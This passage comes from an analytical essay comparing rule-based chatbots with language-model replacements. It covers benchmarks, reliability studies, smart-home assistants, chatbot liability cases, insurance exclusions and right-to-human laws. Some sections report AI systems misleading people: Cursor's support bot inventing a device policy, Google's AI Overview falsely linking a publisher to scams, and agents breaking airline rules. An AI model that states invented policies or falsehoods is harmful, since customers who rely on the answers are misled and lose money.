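If vendors are the main cause, organisations should switch when products retire and contracts come up for renewal, whether or not their own needs have changed. Many users of custom question answering should switch shortly before March 2029. Organisations that handle similar enquiries but use a different supplier or run their own software should keep their rules for longer. On the sound-trade view, organisations should instead switch when models become accurate and cheap enough for their own questions.

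Retirement dates are a better test of this view than renewal dates. A sensible buyer reviews its options whenever a contract ends, so the sound-trade view also predicts switches at renewal. A retirement date applies to every customer at once, including those who were satisfied. Researchers would still have to check whether customers were already leaving before the announcement, because the supplier may have been responding to them, and record where the customers went. If most of them rebuilt their scripts with another supplier, the retirement made them change suppliers but not give up rules.

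The vendor view also differs from the imitation view on which systems will change first. Under the imitation view, a company that wants to look modern will begin with the chatbot its customers see. But when a vendor retires a product, the change affects an internal helpdesk and a public chatbot on the same day if both run on that product. If vendors have this much influence, they can also move customers back towards rules, as Salesforce's return to fixed logic may show.

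A company that switches because of a deadline may never have measured how often its old system was right. Without that figure, it can't tell how much reliability it has lost or gained.

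## How much reliability is lost, and what is gained

Researchers have compared rules and language models on the same tasks, but seldom in the services that organisations replaced. The sound-trade view can explain a switch without the other three views if the new system loses little accuracy or helps many more people, but it has trouble explaining a switch that loses a lot of accuracy and brings little benefit.

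### Rules and a model on the same records

The most direct comparison comes from factory maintenance. Technicians write short, badly spelt notes such as "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", which records a new bearing on a dryer's elevator. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a rule-based system that turns such notes into structured records. It expands abbreviations, looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary and applies checks, such as accepting "belt slippage" only for a machine part that has a belt. Raj gave the same 399 notes to gpt-oss-120b, an open language model, and also tried a hybrid in which the model mainly filled in fields the rules had left blank.

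| Share identified correctly | Model alone | Rules | Rules, with the model filling gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the part failed (failure mode) | 55.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Which part was involved | 87.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Why it failed (root cause) | 46.9% | 62.3% | not reported |
| What the technician did | 92.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| What the technician noticed (symptom) | 53.5% | 59.7% | 61.1% |

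The model often made the same mistake. Some repairs were labelled "Preventive" even though something had worn out, and the model took the label literally and classified them as planned work. When Raj let the model overrule the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the records, and the system named the right cause for 21 of 28 recurring faults, down from 23.

The rules also made safer mistakes. They gave a root cause for only 62% of failures and left the rest blank, but every cause they gave was correct. The model filled some blanks in other fields, adding 13 correct actions and symptoms and 4 wrong ones. When the model disagreed with a rule, the hybrid kept the rule's answer and moved the record up the list for a person to check.

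The test favoured the rules. The notes were synthetic, and Raj wrote the abbreviation table alongside the program that generated them. Real notes would contain abbreviations that no rule covers, and Raj expects accuracy to fall and doesn't know whether the rules would still do better than the model. Raj also tested only one model, with one prompt, at low reasoning effort, and a stronger model might have closed much of the gap. The test still fairly represents how mature rules perform on the text they were written for. Under the sound-trade view, organisations should already keep rules in that situation, so the result is evidence against scrapping them there, but not against the view itself.

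### Scripts that users find cold

In therapy, a script keeps the conversation to a treatment that experts have designed. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) used chatbots that encourage people to exercise to test how much of this control is lost with a language model. Fifteen research associates with psychology degrees wrote more than 1,800 lines of dialogue. Each of 43 participants then talked to four bots. One followed the script exactly, and another used GPT-4o with only a description of the topic. The other two combined GPT-4o with the script. In one, the model was trained further on the script, and in the other, it was given the script's permitted next steps at each turn.

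| | Script only | Model only | Model trained on script | Model given script's next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions asked | 98.8% | 12.6% | 70.2% | 96.4% |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.07 |
| Engagement (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.90 |
| Motivation to change (1 to 5) | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

When a model replaced the script, participants found the bot more empathetic, but none of its other ratings differed significantly from the scripted bot's. Giving the model the script's next steps worked much better. That bot asked nearly all the scripted questions and scored significantly higher than the scripted bot on empathy, engagement and motivation. In a ten-day follow-up with 21 people, a bot that used less than 40% of the experts' text did about as well as one that used all of it, so a model may also reduce how much experts need to write.

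The model-only bot had never seen the scripted questions, so the 12.6% figure shows that it departed from the protocol, not that it asked bad questions. Participants gave both bots the same score (3.13) for following the principles of motivational interviewing, the counselling technique behind some of the scripts, although the participants were not therapists.

Ratings are also a poor way to detect rare, serious errors. If one conversation in 100 contained harmful advice like Tessa's diet tips, there would be a 65% chance of finding no such advice in 43 conversations.

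*Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) studies a bot that plays a bullied child so that children's helpline volunteers can practise. In the original version, rules track what the child believes and wants, and select a prewritten reply. In the hybrid version, the rules still track the child's state, but a small open model, Llama 3.2, interprets the volunteer's messages and rewords the replies. The model also writes its own reply when a message matches no known intent.

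Of the 37 people who tried both, 26 preferred the hybrid. They rated it as more human-like (0.79 against 0.35 on a scale from −3 to 3) and had a more positive attitude towards it (0.86 against 0.13). The evidence that it was more engaging was weak. In a separate check on 12 messages containing 14 intents, the model recognised all 14 and the rule-based version recognised 12. The participants were paid online recruits, not helpline volunteers, and the study did not measure whether they became better counsellors.

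Both studies support hybrids, which suggests that organisations can keep their rules and still offer much of what users like about language models. An organisation that deletes its script to make its bot sound warmer therefore probably gives up more control than it needs to.

### Calculations with exact answers

Tax and benefits are a harder test for language models, because a program with the correct rules and facts always gives the right answer.

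Early models did badly even with few rules. *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) gave models ten rules from American Airlines' baggage policy, asked what groups of passengers would pay, and checked the answers against totals calculated by scripts. After seeing one worked example, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 63% of the easiest totals right and 46% of the hardest. On the hardest problems, it used 93% of the relevant rules and applied 96% of the rules it used correctly. A total is right only if every relevant rule is applied correctly, so small error rates on individual rules made more than half of the hardest totals wrong.

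Income tax involves many more rules. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) draws on the tests that the software company Column Tax uses for its own rule-based tax engine. Models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated fewer than a third of the simplified US returns correctly. A return counted as correct only if every line that the test checked matched exactly, because the tax authority expects exact figures.

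Models have improved a lot since then. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, tested nine models on 55 invented taxpayers for the 2025 tax year. The researchers wrote 3,142 executable rules, had an accountant check each against its legal source, and used the rules to produce the correct returns. The models had 30 minutes per case and could consult official guidance and question a simulated taxpayer, who answered only the exact question asked.

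Claude Opus 5.5 did best on complete returns, with every important field correct in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result in 81.8% of cases and filled in 91.9% of the important fields correctly. The two tests are too different to measure how fast models are improving, but they are clearly improving. Even so, Claude Fable 5.1, the best model on final results, would have given about one taxpayer in five a wrong result.

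The comparison with the rules is not quite equal, because the rule system started with all the facts, while the models had to identify what was missing and ask for it. Commercial tax software collects the facts through a fixed series of questions, which takes people longer to answer but doesn't depend on the software detecting what is missing.

Arithmetic no longer seems to be the main difficulty for language models. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers corporate tax research, calculation was the easiest category, and Fable 5.1 scored 87.97% on it. Finding the right rule or source was harder, with scores ranging from 44.23% for GPT-5.5 to 81.29% for GLM 5.3. A rule-based system avoids this search because its developers found the rules in advance, but its answers go out of date if they don't update it when the law changes.

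The rules for public benefits also vary from place to place. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) contains 459 scenarios about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and scores answers against checklists that policy experts approved. On 12 October 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%. Models did worst when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, when the policy had changed recently, or when several rules interacted.

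In a study published in June, the company varied what the models could do:

| Average score | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| One question, one answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Model may ask follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Follow-up questions helped far more than web search, which suggests that many wrong answers came from a lack of information about the person. A rule-based eligibility form has an advantage because it is designed to collect every relevant fact. But a form that only checks eligibility offers no guidance on what to do about a missed interview. Vals AI didn't test forms or caseworkers on its questions, and the models it tested lacked the internal manuals that an agency could give its own chatbot.

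The scores also show that renting a newer model does not guarantee better answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about six points lower than Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol about ten points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an organisation that upgraded without testing could have made its answers worse. The most accurate model, Opus 5, took about 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per question, while MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.94% for 8 cents.

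Organisations can combine a language model with fixed rules. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for organisations that support people with mental health and related needs. A language model extracts a person's age, income and savings from a description, and fixed formulas then assess whether the person is likely to qualify for each benefit. The designers did this because a model answering from memory could give outdated or incorrect information. As in other hybrids, the answer will still be wrong if the model misreads a fact, but staff can check three numbers much faster than a page of reasoning.

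### Two years of progress in accuracy and reliability

Accuracy scores like these cover only one aspect of reliability. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues measured others, using four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, meaning that repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources
- robustness, meaning that performance holds up when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format or a user rewords the request
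- predictability, meaning that the system's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right
- safety, meaning that the system seldom breaks its operating rules and does little harm when it does

The researchers divided these into twelve measures. For a task on which a system succeeds with probability p, the measure of outcome consistency is:

C = (2p − 1)²

C is 1 for a task that the system always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task that it solves half the time. The researchers average C over all tasks. Like pass^k, this average separates agents with the same accuracy. An agent that solves every task 90% of the time scores 0.64, while one that always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the other scores 1. A broken scripted bot that fails every task every time also scores 1, so a high score is only useful alongside high accuracy.

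The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and asked the models to rate their own confidence.

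Testing each task only five times somewhat overstates how consistent models are. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would score about 0.71 for consistency on average, instead of 0.64, because it would often succeed on all five runs even though it can fail.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, but many gave different results when someone reworded a request, as customers often do.

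Other measures improved noticeably. Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated: tasks they rated as 80% certain succeeded closer to 80% of the time. The newest models also broke far fewer of the airline's rules, such as the rule to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. Most violations were not severe, and the most common kind for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

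Better calibration could make a switch much safer if a company hands low-confidence cases to its staff. For this to work, the model must also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, an ability the researchers call discrimination. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff find the failures. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA.

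The results only partly weaken the argument that companies can switch now and wait for better models to fix the problems, because consistency can't stay low once accuracy is very high. If a model succeeds on 99% of attempts, its average consistency (C) can't be below 0.96, however its failures are distributed. Companies that expect models to become that accurate on their own customers' questions could reasonably expect most of the inconsistency to disappear. The models in the study had not reached that accuracy on complex tasks.

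The study also used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Its newest models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their developers have all since released stronger ones. Most importantly here, it compared language models only with one another, not with rule-based systems. A scripted bot would have scored 1 for outcome consistency on identical requests, but it might have done worse than any of the models on reworded ones, and it couldn't have attempted most of GAIA.

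The researchers argue that the reliability a system needs depends on whether anyone checks its work. An agent that unpredictably fails on one task in ten can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but it may be unacceptable when it acts alone. A language model that replaces a scripted chatbot acts alone, because customers usually rely on its answers directly.

### The voice assistants in people's homes

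The largest direct replacements have probably been in people's homes. Amazon and Google have replaced their older voice assistants with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, which are built on language models. According to Briefly's *The problems with AI in the smart home*, this is the biggest change in home control since the first smart speakers. Google's announcement, *Gemini for Home*, described the old way of talking to a home as "rigid, specific commands" and promised natural conversation instead.

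Households did gain an assistant that could handle more ways of phrasing a request. A Consumer Reports reviewer described a user whose pauses, "ums" and repeated words had regularly confused the old Alexa, which often replied that it wasn't sure how to help. Alexa+ understood him almost every time, answered his questions in detail, and controlled devices without needing exact wording.

But people use voice assistants mostly for simple commands, where the old systems had little room for improvement. Anish Kattukaran, chief product officer of Google Home and Nest, said in Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over* that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10". The article points out that a chatbot's tendency to interpret requests is unwelcome when someone only wants the lights off.

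Some invented numbers show why this standard is so demanding. A household that gives 20 commands a day will see a failure every two or three days if 98% of them work, but only one every 50 days if 99.9% do. Routines, which run several actions from one phrase, fail more often. If a bedtime routine has five steps and each works 98% of the time, at least one step will fail about one night in ten.

Early reviews of the new assistants were often negative. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, David Pogue asked how to see a history of past commands, and Alexa+ directed him to three buttons that didn't exist in its app. Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff for Now* found many complaints on Reddit about Alexa+'s slow and inaccurate responses, and its reviewer was unimpressed after a couple of months with Gemini for Home. According to the article, people had made the same complaints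 about the older assistants, so not all of these problems got worse with the switch.

Google was still repairing basic functions a year after it began the change. In August 2026, users remained unhappy despite a round of upgrades, according to *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (Morgan, 2026). The next month, Google fixed problems with setting alarms and adding items to lists, according to *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026). The same update let people combine a music command and a lighting command in one sentence. At the end of October, *Gemini acting funny?* (Diaz, 2026) described the assistant as having struggled recently and reported another large set of fixes.

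By late November, opinion seemed to be improving. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, described a Reddit user who had expected the new assistant to be horrible but was impressed by how quickly it switched lights on and off. Two days later, Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, reported that Google had finished speeding up common commands and fixed faults in follow-up commands and in stopping music.

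One interpretation is that households had a bad year after the switch but now have a better assistant than before. This would fit the sound-trade view, especially its argument about learning from early use. But complaints and praise on Reddit come from people who chose to post, and none of these reports gives an error rate for either the old or the new system. The user in Steele's article also gave in and upgraded to stop the notifications about Gemini, not to get a better service, which fits the vendor view better.

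A manufacturer could keep the gains and avoid much of the loss by sending recognised commands to fixed code and using the language model for everything else. "Turn off the kitchen lights" would then work as it always had. But the system still needs a way to identify simple requests, and a program that only searches for familiar phrases could confuse "turn off everything except the kitchen" with that command.

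### Running both systems on the same requests

An organisation could run both systems on real requests to measure what it loses and gains by switching. NatWest's test of its fraud agent came close to this, but most of the callers were simulated.

The organisation can send a single request, such as a question about refunds, to both systems and show the customer one of the answers. Staff who don't know which system produced which answer can then grade both. This doesn't work for longer conversations, because the two systems may ask different questions and the customer can reply to only one of them. For these, the organisation has to assign customers to a system at random, as Alibaba did when it compared its AI agent with human staff.

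Graders should record wrong answers separately from failures to answer, and note how much harm each wrong answer could do. Sending a sample of requests through both systems several times, with the wording changed, would show how much each customer's answer depends on luck or phrasing.

Such a test doesn't have to be large. An organisation needs about 280 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 in each group, which a large bank or airline could reach quickly. Rare disasters are harder to find, because an organisation would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error of a kind that happens once in 10,000.

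With these figures, managers could replace the invented numbers in the break-even calculation with their own. The switch would be justified, whatever first prompted it, if the value of the extra correct answers exceeded the losses from the extra errors, including harm to customers. If an organisation switched even though the losses were greater, imitation, career interests or vendor influence would be more likely explanations.

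The comparison is possible only while the old system still runs. Microsoft has already closed LUIS, and Google plans to finish replacing Assistant on its home devices in August 2027.

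## Who pays when a company's chatbot is wrong

Replacing a rule-based system with a language model can be profitable for a company even when it harms customers, unless someone makes the company pay for the harm. If courts, regulators, insurers and departing customers together make errors expensive, managers who switched carelessly should soon regret it, whatever their motive. Otherwise, the company's financial results are unlikely to count against managers who switched to follow fashion or advance their careers.

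### What Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger

In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died on 11 November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which said that the policy did not apply once the journey was over.

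Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the bot. Air Canada still would not refund the difference.

The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to prove five things:

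1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The customer suffered a loss as a result.

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Air Canada answered the negligence claim by pointing out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another. It found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable for the same reason. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice for the full fare.

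Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot". Air Canada also relied on the ticket's contract terms, but this defence failed because it never supplied them. The defence might work better for a company that did.

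The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. (It made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. On its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

### An older bot than most accounts suggest

An Air Canada spokesperson said that the bot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Moffatt used the bot 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how the bot worked. Many accounts still present the case as one about a language model. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, describes it under a heading about "AI chatbot hallucinations".

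The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests that the bot may have been rule-based, with an inaccurate or outdated script. Nobody has confirmed this, though it would fit the employee's plan to fix the problem by updating the bot. If it is right, the bot probably gave the same wrong answer to every passenger who asked about claiming after a journey. The most famous "AI chatbot" failure would then be an example of what goes wrong when nobody keeps the rules up to date, and it couldn't support the claim that language models are less reliable.

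McMillan still advises companies to consider a simple rule-based bot as the safer option. This is sensible because a company can read every stored reply in advance, though that only helps if someone does so.

Under the tribunal's reasoning, a company can't escape liability for its chatbot's mistakes by blaming a language model or by keeping a scripted system. However, small-claims decisions carry little weight as precedent. Lawyers quoted by National Magazine also raised questions that the decision leaves open, including whether a company that tested its model to an established standard would still be negligent, and whether customers can reasonably rely on a system they know to be unreliable.

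A company might also try to pass the cost to the developer of its AI. The same lawyers thought the developer would blame the company for training or testing the system badly, much as a staffing agency and an employer might blame each other for a poor temporary worker. Canadian courts had not yet decided whether a developer owes any duty to a customer with whom it has no contract. If developers owe no such duty, a developer whose contract with the company excludes liability can promote language models without paying for their mistakes.

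### Cases in which a model did invent something

In April 2025, users of the coding assistant Cursor were being logged out when they switched between devices. A support bot called "Sam" told one of them by email that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. No such policy existed. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread quickly among programmers and that some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, apologised and said it was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

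No court was involved, and the company has not said how much revenue it lost. But the error was probably more expensive than Moffatt's award, because many customers learned of it at once through online forums. Cursor's users are programmers who discuss their tools in public and can easily switch to others. A gas supplier's customers, by contrast, might each have received the same invented policy without learning that others had too.

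In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich went further than the Canadian tribunal. The case concerned the AI Overviews that Google displays with its search results. When someone typed the name of a publishing house, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then stated that there were signs of scams and linked the publisher to dubious companies with which it had no connection. None of the web pages that Google cited made that link.

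The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, so Google was directly liable. Google had argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that Google was still liable for a statement even if users could check it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every source. The Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument about double-checking.

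Moffatt had to prove negligence and won damages, whereas the publisher didn't have to prove fault but won only an order forbidding Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual. Google is challenging the interim order, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

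The same reasoning might not apply to a shop or a bank that rents its model. The court relied partly on the fact that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, and a company that rents a model controls much less. But the company still chooses to put the model in front of its customers, which the court also thought important.

### How many errors lead to a payment

In the illustrative calculation, switching to a language model saved money as long as each added error cost the company less than about $63. Moffatt's damages were C$650.88, about ten times that amount if Canadian and American dollars are treated as equal. Switching therefore still saves money if fewer than about one in ten added errors leads to damages of that size. With interest and fees included, the limit is about one in 13.

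Most errors will probably never get that far. The customer has to lose money, realise that the chatbot was to blame, keep some evidence, carry on after the company's first refusal and then win. Moffatt had a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline over several months and waited 15 months from the first application for a decision. Here is an invented example of how the numbers fall away:

| Stage | Errors remaining out of 100 |
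|---|---|
| Model gives a wrong answer | 100 |
| Customer loses $650.88 because of it | 50 |
| Customer realises why | 25 |
| Customer pursues a claim | 2.5 |
| Customer wins | 2 |

The company then pays an average of $13 per error, well below $63. Customers lose an average of $325 per error before any compensation, so the company bears only 4% of the harm. For the company to bear all of the harm, a court would have to award each successful customer 25 times their loss.

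Courts usually award customers only what they lost. Air Canada refused Moffatt's request for a C$650.88 refund, lost the case, and had to pay that amount plus just C$161.14 in interest and fees. A company that refuses every such request will save money if most customers give up, even if it loses every case that reaches a tribunal.

This leaves out lawyers, staff time and bad publicity, which may cost far more than the award. If each successful claim cost the company $10,000 in total, the two claims in the example would cost an average of $200 per error, and switching would lose money. The result depends mostly on costs that companies don't publish. McMillan advises companies to consider settling chatbot cases out of court, noting that a claim for C$812.02 made international news. Companies that follow this advice will limit the publicity and make it harder for outsiders to count the claims.

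### What insurers exclude

A company's insurer may pay for its chatbot's errors, but some insurers want to stop covering them. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. They cite lawsuits such as Wolf River Electric's, which seeks at least $110 million from Google.

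Many American insurers use standard policy wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. ISO's new exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). The last category normally includes defamation. These exclusions could matter to a charity whose bot gives dangerous diet advice, as Tessa did, or to a company whose bot makes false claims about a competitor. They matter less for a wrong answer about a refund, which usually causes only a financial loss. Companies tend to insure against such losses with a separate errors and omissions policy, and WR Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies too.

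The definitions of AI in insurance exclusions could make cover more expensive or harder to get for a language model than for a script. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI as a learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A bot that sends stored paragraphs would seem to fall outside this definition, even if a trained classifier chooses which paragraph to send. A company could then have cover for harmful advice that an employee wrote but not for the same advice from a model. WR Berkley's wording is broader and might apply to the classifier as well.

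It isn't clear how many companies this affects. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expects the exclusions to spread quickly, but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead. Older policies may also cover AI because they don't mention it.

The exclusions show that insurers are worried about large claims, but not that they have already paid many. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but none of the three categories that Insurance Journal lists from the study is about a company giving its customers wrong information: patents (11.9% of cases), copyright (11.2%), and privacy and similar personal claims (10.2%).

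### The right to reach a human

Legislators are requiring companies to let customers reach a person, but have mostly avoided setting a standard of accuracy for chatbots. Californians will have a right to a human customer service agent from 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. It must not present a chatbot as human. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care or billing.

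The penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer stuck with a chatbot can't sue under it. It's unclear from the text whether each customer counts as a separate violation. If so, the penalty for a thousand customers could approach $10 million. If they all count as one violation, the penalty is trivial for a business of this size.

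A narrower California law has applied to food delivery platforms since 1 January 2026. They must refund customers in full and provide access to a human when automation can't solve the problem, according to *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (Morehouse, 2026).

New York City's proposed rules come closer to penalising wrong answers. Companies would have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). They would also have to connect customers to a person quickly if the chatbot can't do what they ask (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*). Using an automated system without saying so at the start would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for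 automated customer service*.

Neither measure favours rules over language models. The New York proposal explicitly includes phone menus, and California's right to a human covers every channel a business uses for customer service. But the right may cost a company more if it uses a language model, because the model answers more customers without staff, and any of them could now ask for a person. Suppose one in ten of the customers answered by either system in the illustration does so. At $6 each, that adds $240 to the cost of the rules and $450 to the cost of the model, and the break-even cost per error falls from about $63 to $56. The change is small unless customers ask for a person much more often when they know they are talking to AI.

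A right to speak to a human also makes the containment rate less misleading, because some customers who would have given up and been counted as successes will reach staff instead.

Disclosing that a chatbot is a bot could weaken customers' claims. To win a claim like Moffatt's, a customer must have relied on the answer reasonably, and a company could argue that nobody should rely on a bot once they know it is one. The Munich court did not accept a similar argument, but it was applying different law. California's law explicitly leaves businesses' other legal duties in place, though that doesn't settle what counts as reasonable reliance.

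### How customers react

Customers can also penalise a company by complaining, giving it low ratings or leaving. Alibaba's field experiment is the best evidence on ratings, although it compared the AI agent with human staff rather than with a rule-based system. Before the experiment, a rule-based chatbot sorted customers' problems and passed on those it couldn't solve.

Only 5.8% of the chats were standardised enough for the agent. As Wang and colleagues report, those chats were 16.8% shorter with the agent, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers also looked separately at 11,069 chats that the agent had started, and matched each with a similar chat handled entirely by a person:

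| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Rating | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished without help | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | no significant difference |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Software flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 percentage points more |
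| Supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) |

Customers gave low ratings even when the agent handled the case alone and they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers think that customers disliked how the agent communicated, not the solutions it gave. The ratings may therefore be a poor measure of errors, and customers might also give high ratings to a friendly agent that misinformed them.

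The low ratings were also less of a problem for the company than they appear. Workers with the agent could give more attention to their other chats, whose ratings rose by 0.09 points. These chats were far more numerous, so the average rating across all chats did not change significantly. Chats also became 3.2% shorter. On these figures, it was defensible for Alibaba to extend the agent to all its workers immediately, although customers with standard problems got a service they liked less.

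Supervisors had little financial reason to improve those chats. Alibaba paid them a quality bonus for chats they handled themselves, but paid for the agent's chats based only on how many there were. The experiment lasted 17 days and didn't measure whether unhappy customers later bought less, which would have been the more serious cost.

A survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner in February and March 2026 suggests that customers remember bad experiences with chatbots. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience, according to *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026). While 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company, only 7% had used one. Gartner advises putting "reliability over reach" by starting with problems that the chatbot can nearly always solve.

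Customers who give up on a chatbot may stay with the company and phone instead. In the illustration, a customer who makes five later calls that the bot could have handled adds $30 in staff costs, nearly half the break-even cost of an error. If many customers who notice an error do this, the switch is less profitable than it first appears.

These survey answers are limited evidence against language models. People often don't do what they tell surveys they would, and the reported results don't separate scripted bots from language models. Rule-based bots also frustrate customers, typically by repeating that they didn't understand. A language model that answers more questions could mean fewer customers give up. Only the errors that customers notice harm the company, so it may suffer little from the ones that harm customers most.

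### The figures that would settle the point

A company could find out fairly cheaply whether the share of its chatbot's errors that lead to a paid claim is above or below the limit of one in ten. If the chatbot's error rate is 5%, staff would need to check the answers in about 600 randomly chosen conversations from the previous year, which should turn up about 30 errors. If none of the 30 had led to a payment, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one error in ten does. It should then contact the affected customers and put things right. The total cost of doing so would show how much harm those customers had previously been left to bear.

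Companies have to count errors by checking conversations, because people who don't notice a wrong answer don't complain about it. Complaints could therefore fall after a switch because the new system's wrong answers are more convincing, even if it is no more accurate.

The cost per claim is harder for outsiders to establish. Insurers could publish the number of claims per million conversations, the average payment and the legal costs, separately for scripted bots and language models. If language models produced few claims despite frequent errors, the view that switching is a sound trade would explain why companies do it, but customers would be paying for much of the saving. If claims were frequent and expensive and companies kept switching anyway, that would count against this view.

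Claims data would say less about public agencies, whose users often can't go elsewhere after a wrong answer.

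## Errors in public services

Public bodies such as city governments and benefits agencies have no profits to protect and no competitors to lose customers to. If they adopt language models as eagerly as companies do, fear of losing business can't be the whole explanation. But they have tight budgets, and their leaders have elections to win. People who rely on public services can lose income or break the law by following a wrong answer.

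### New York City's business chatbot

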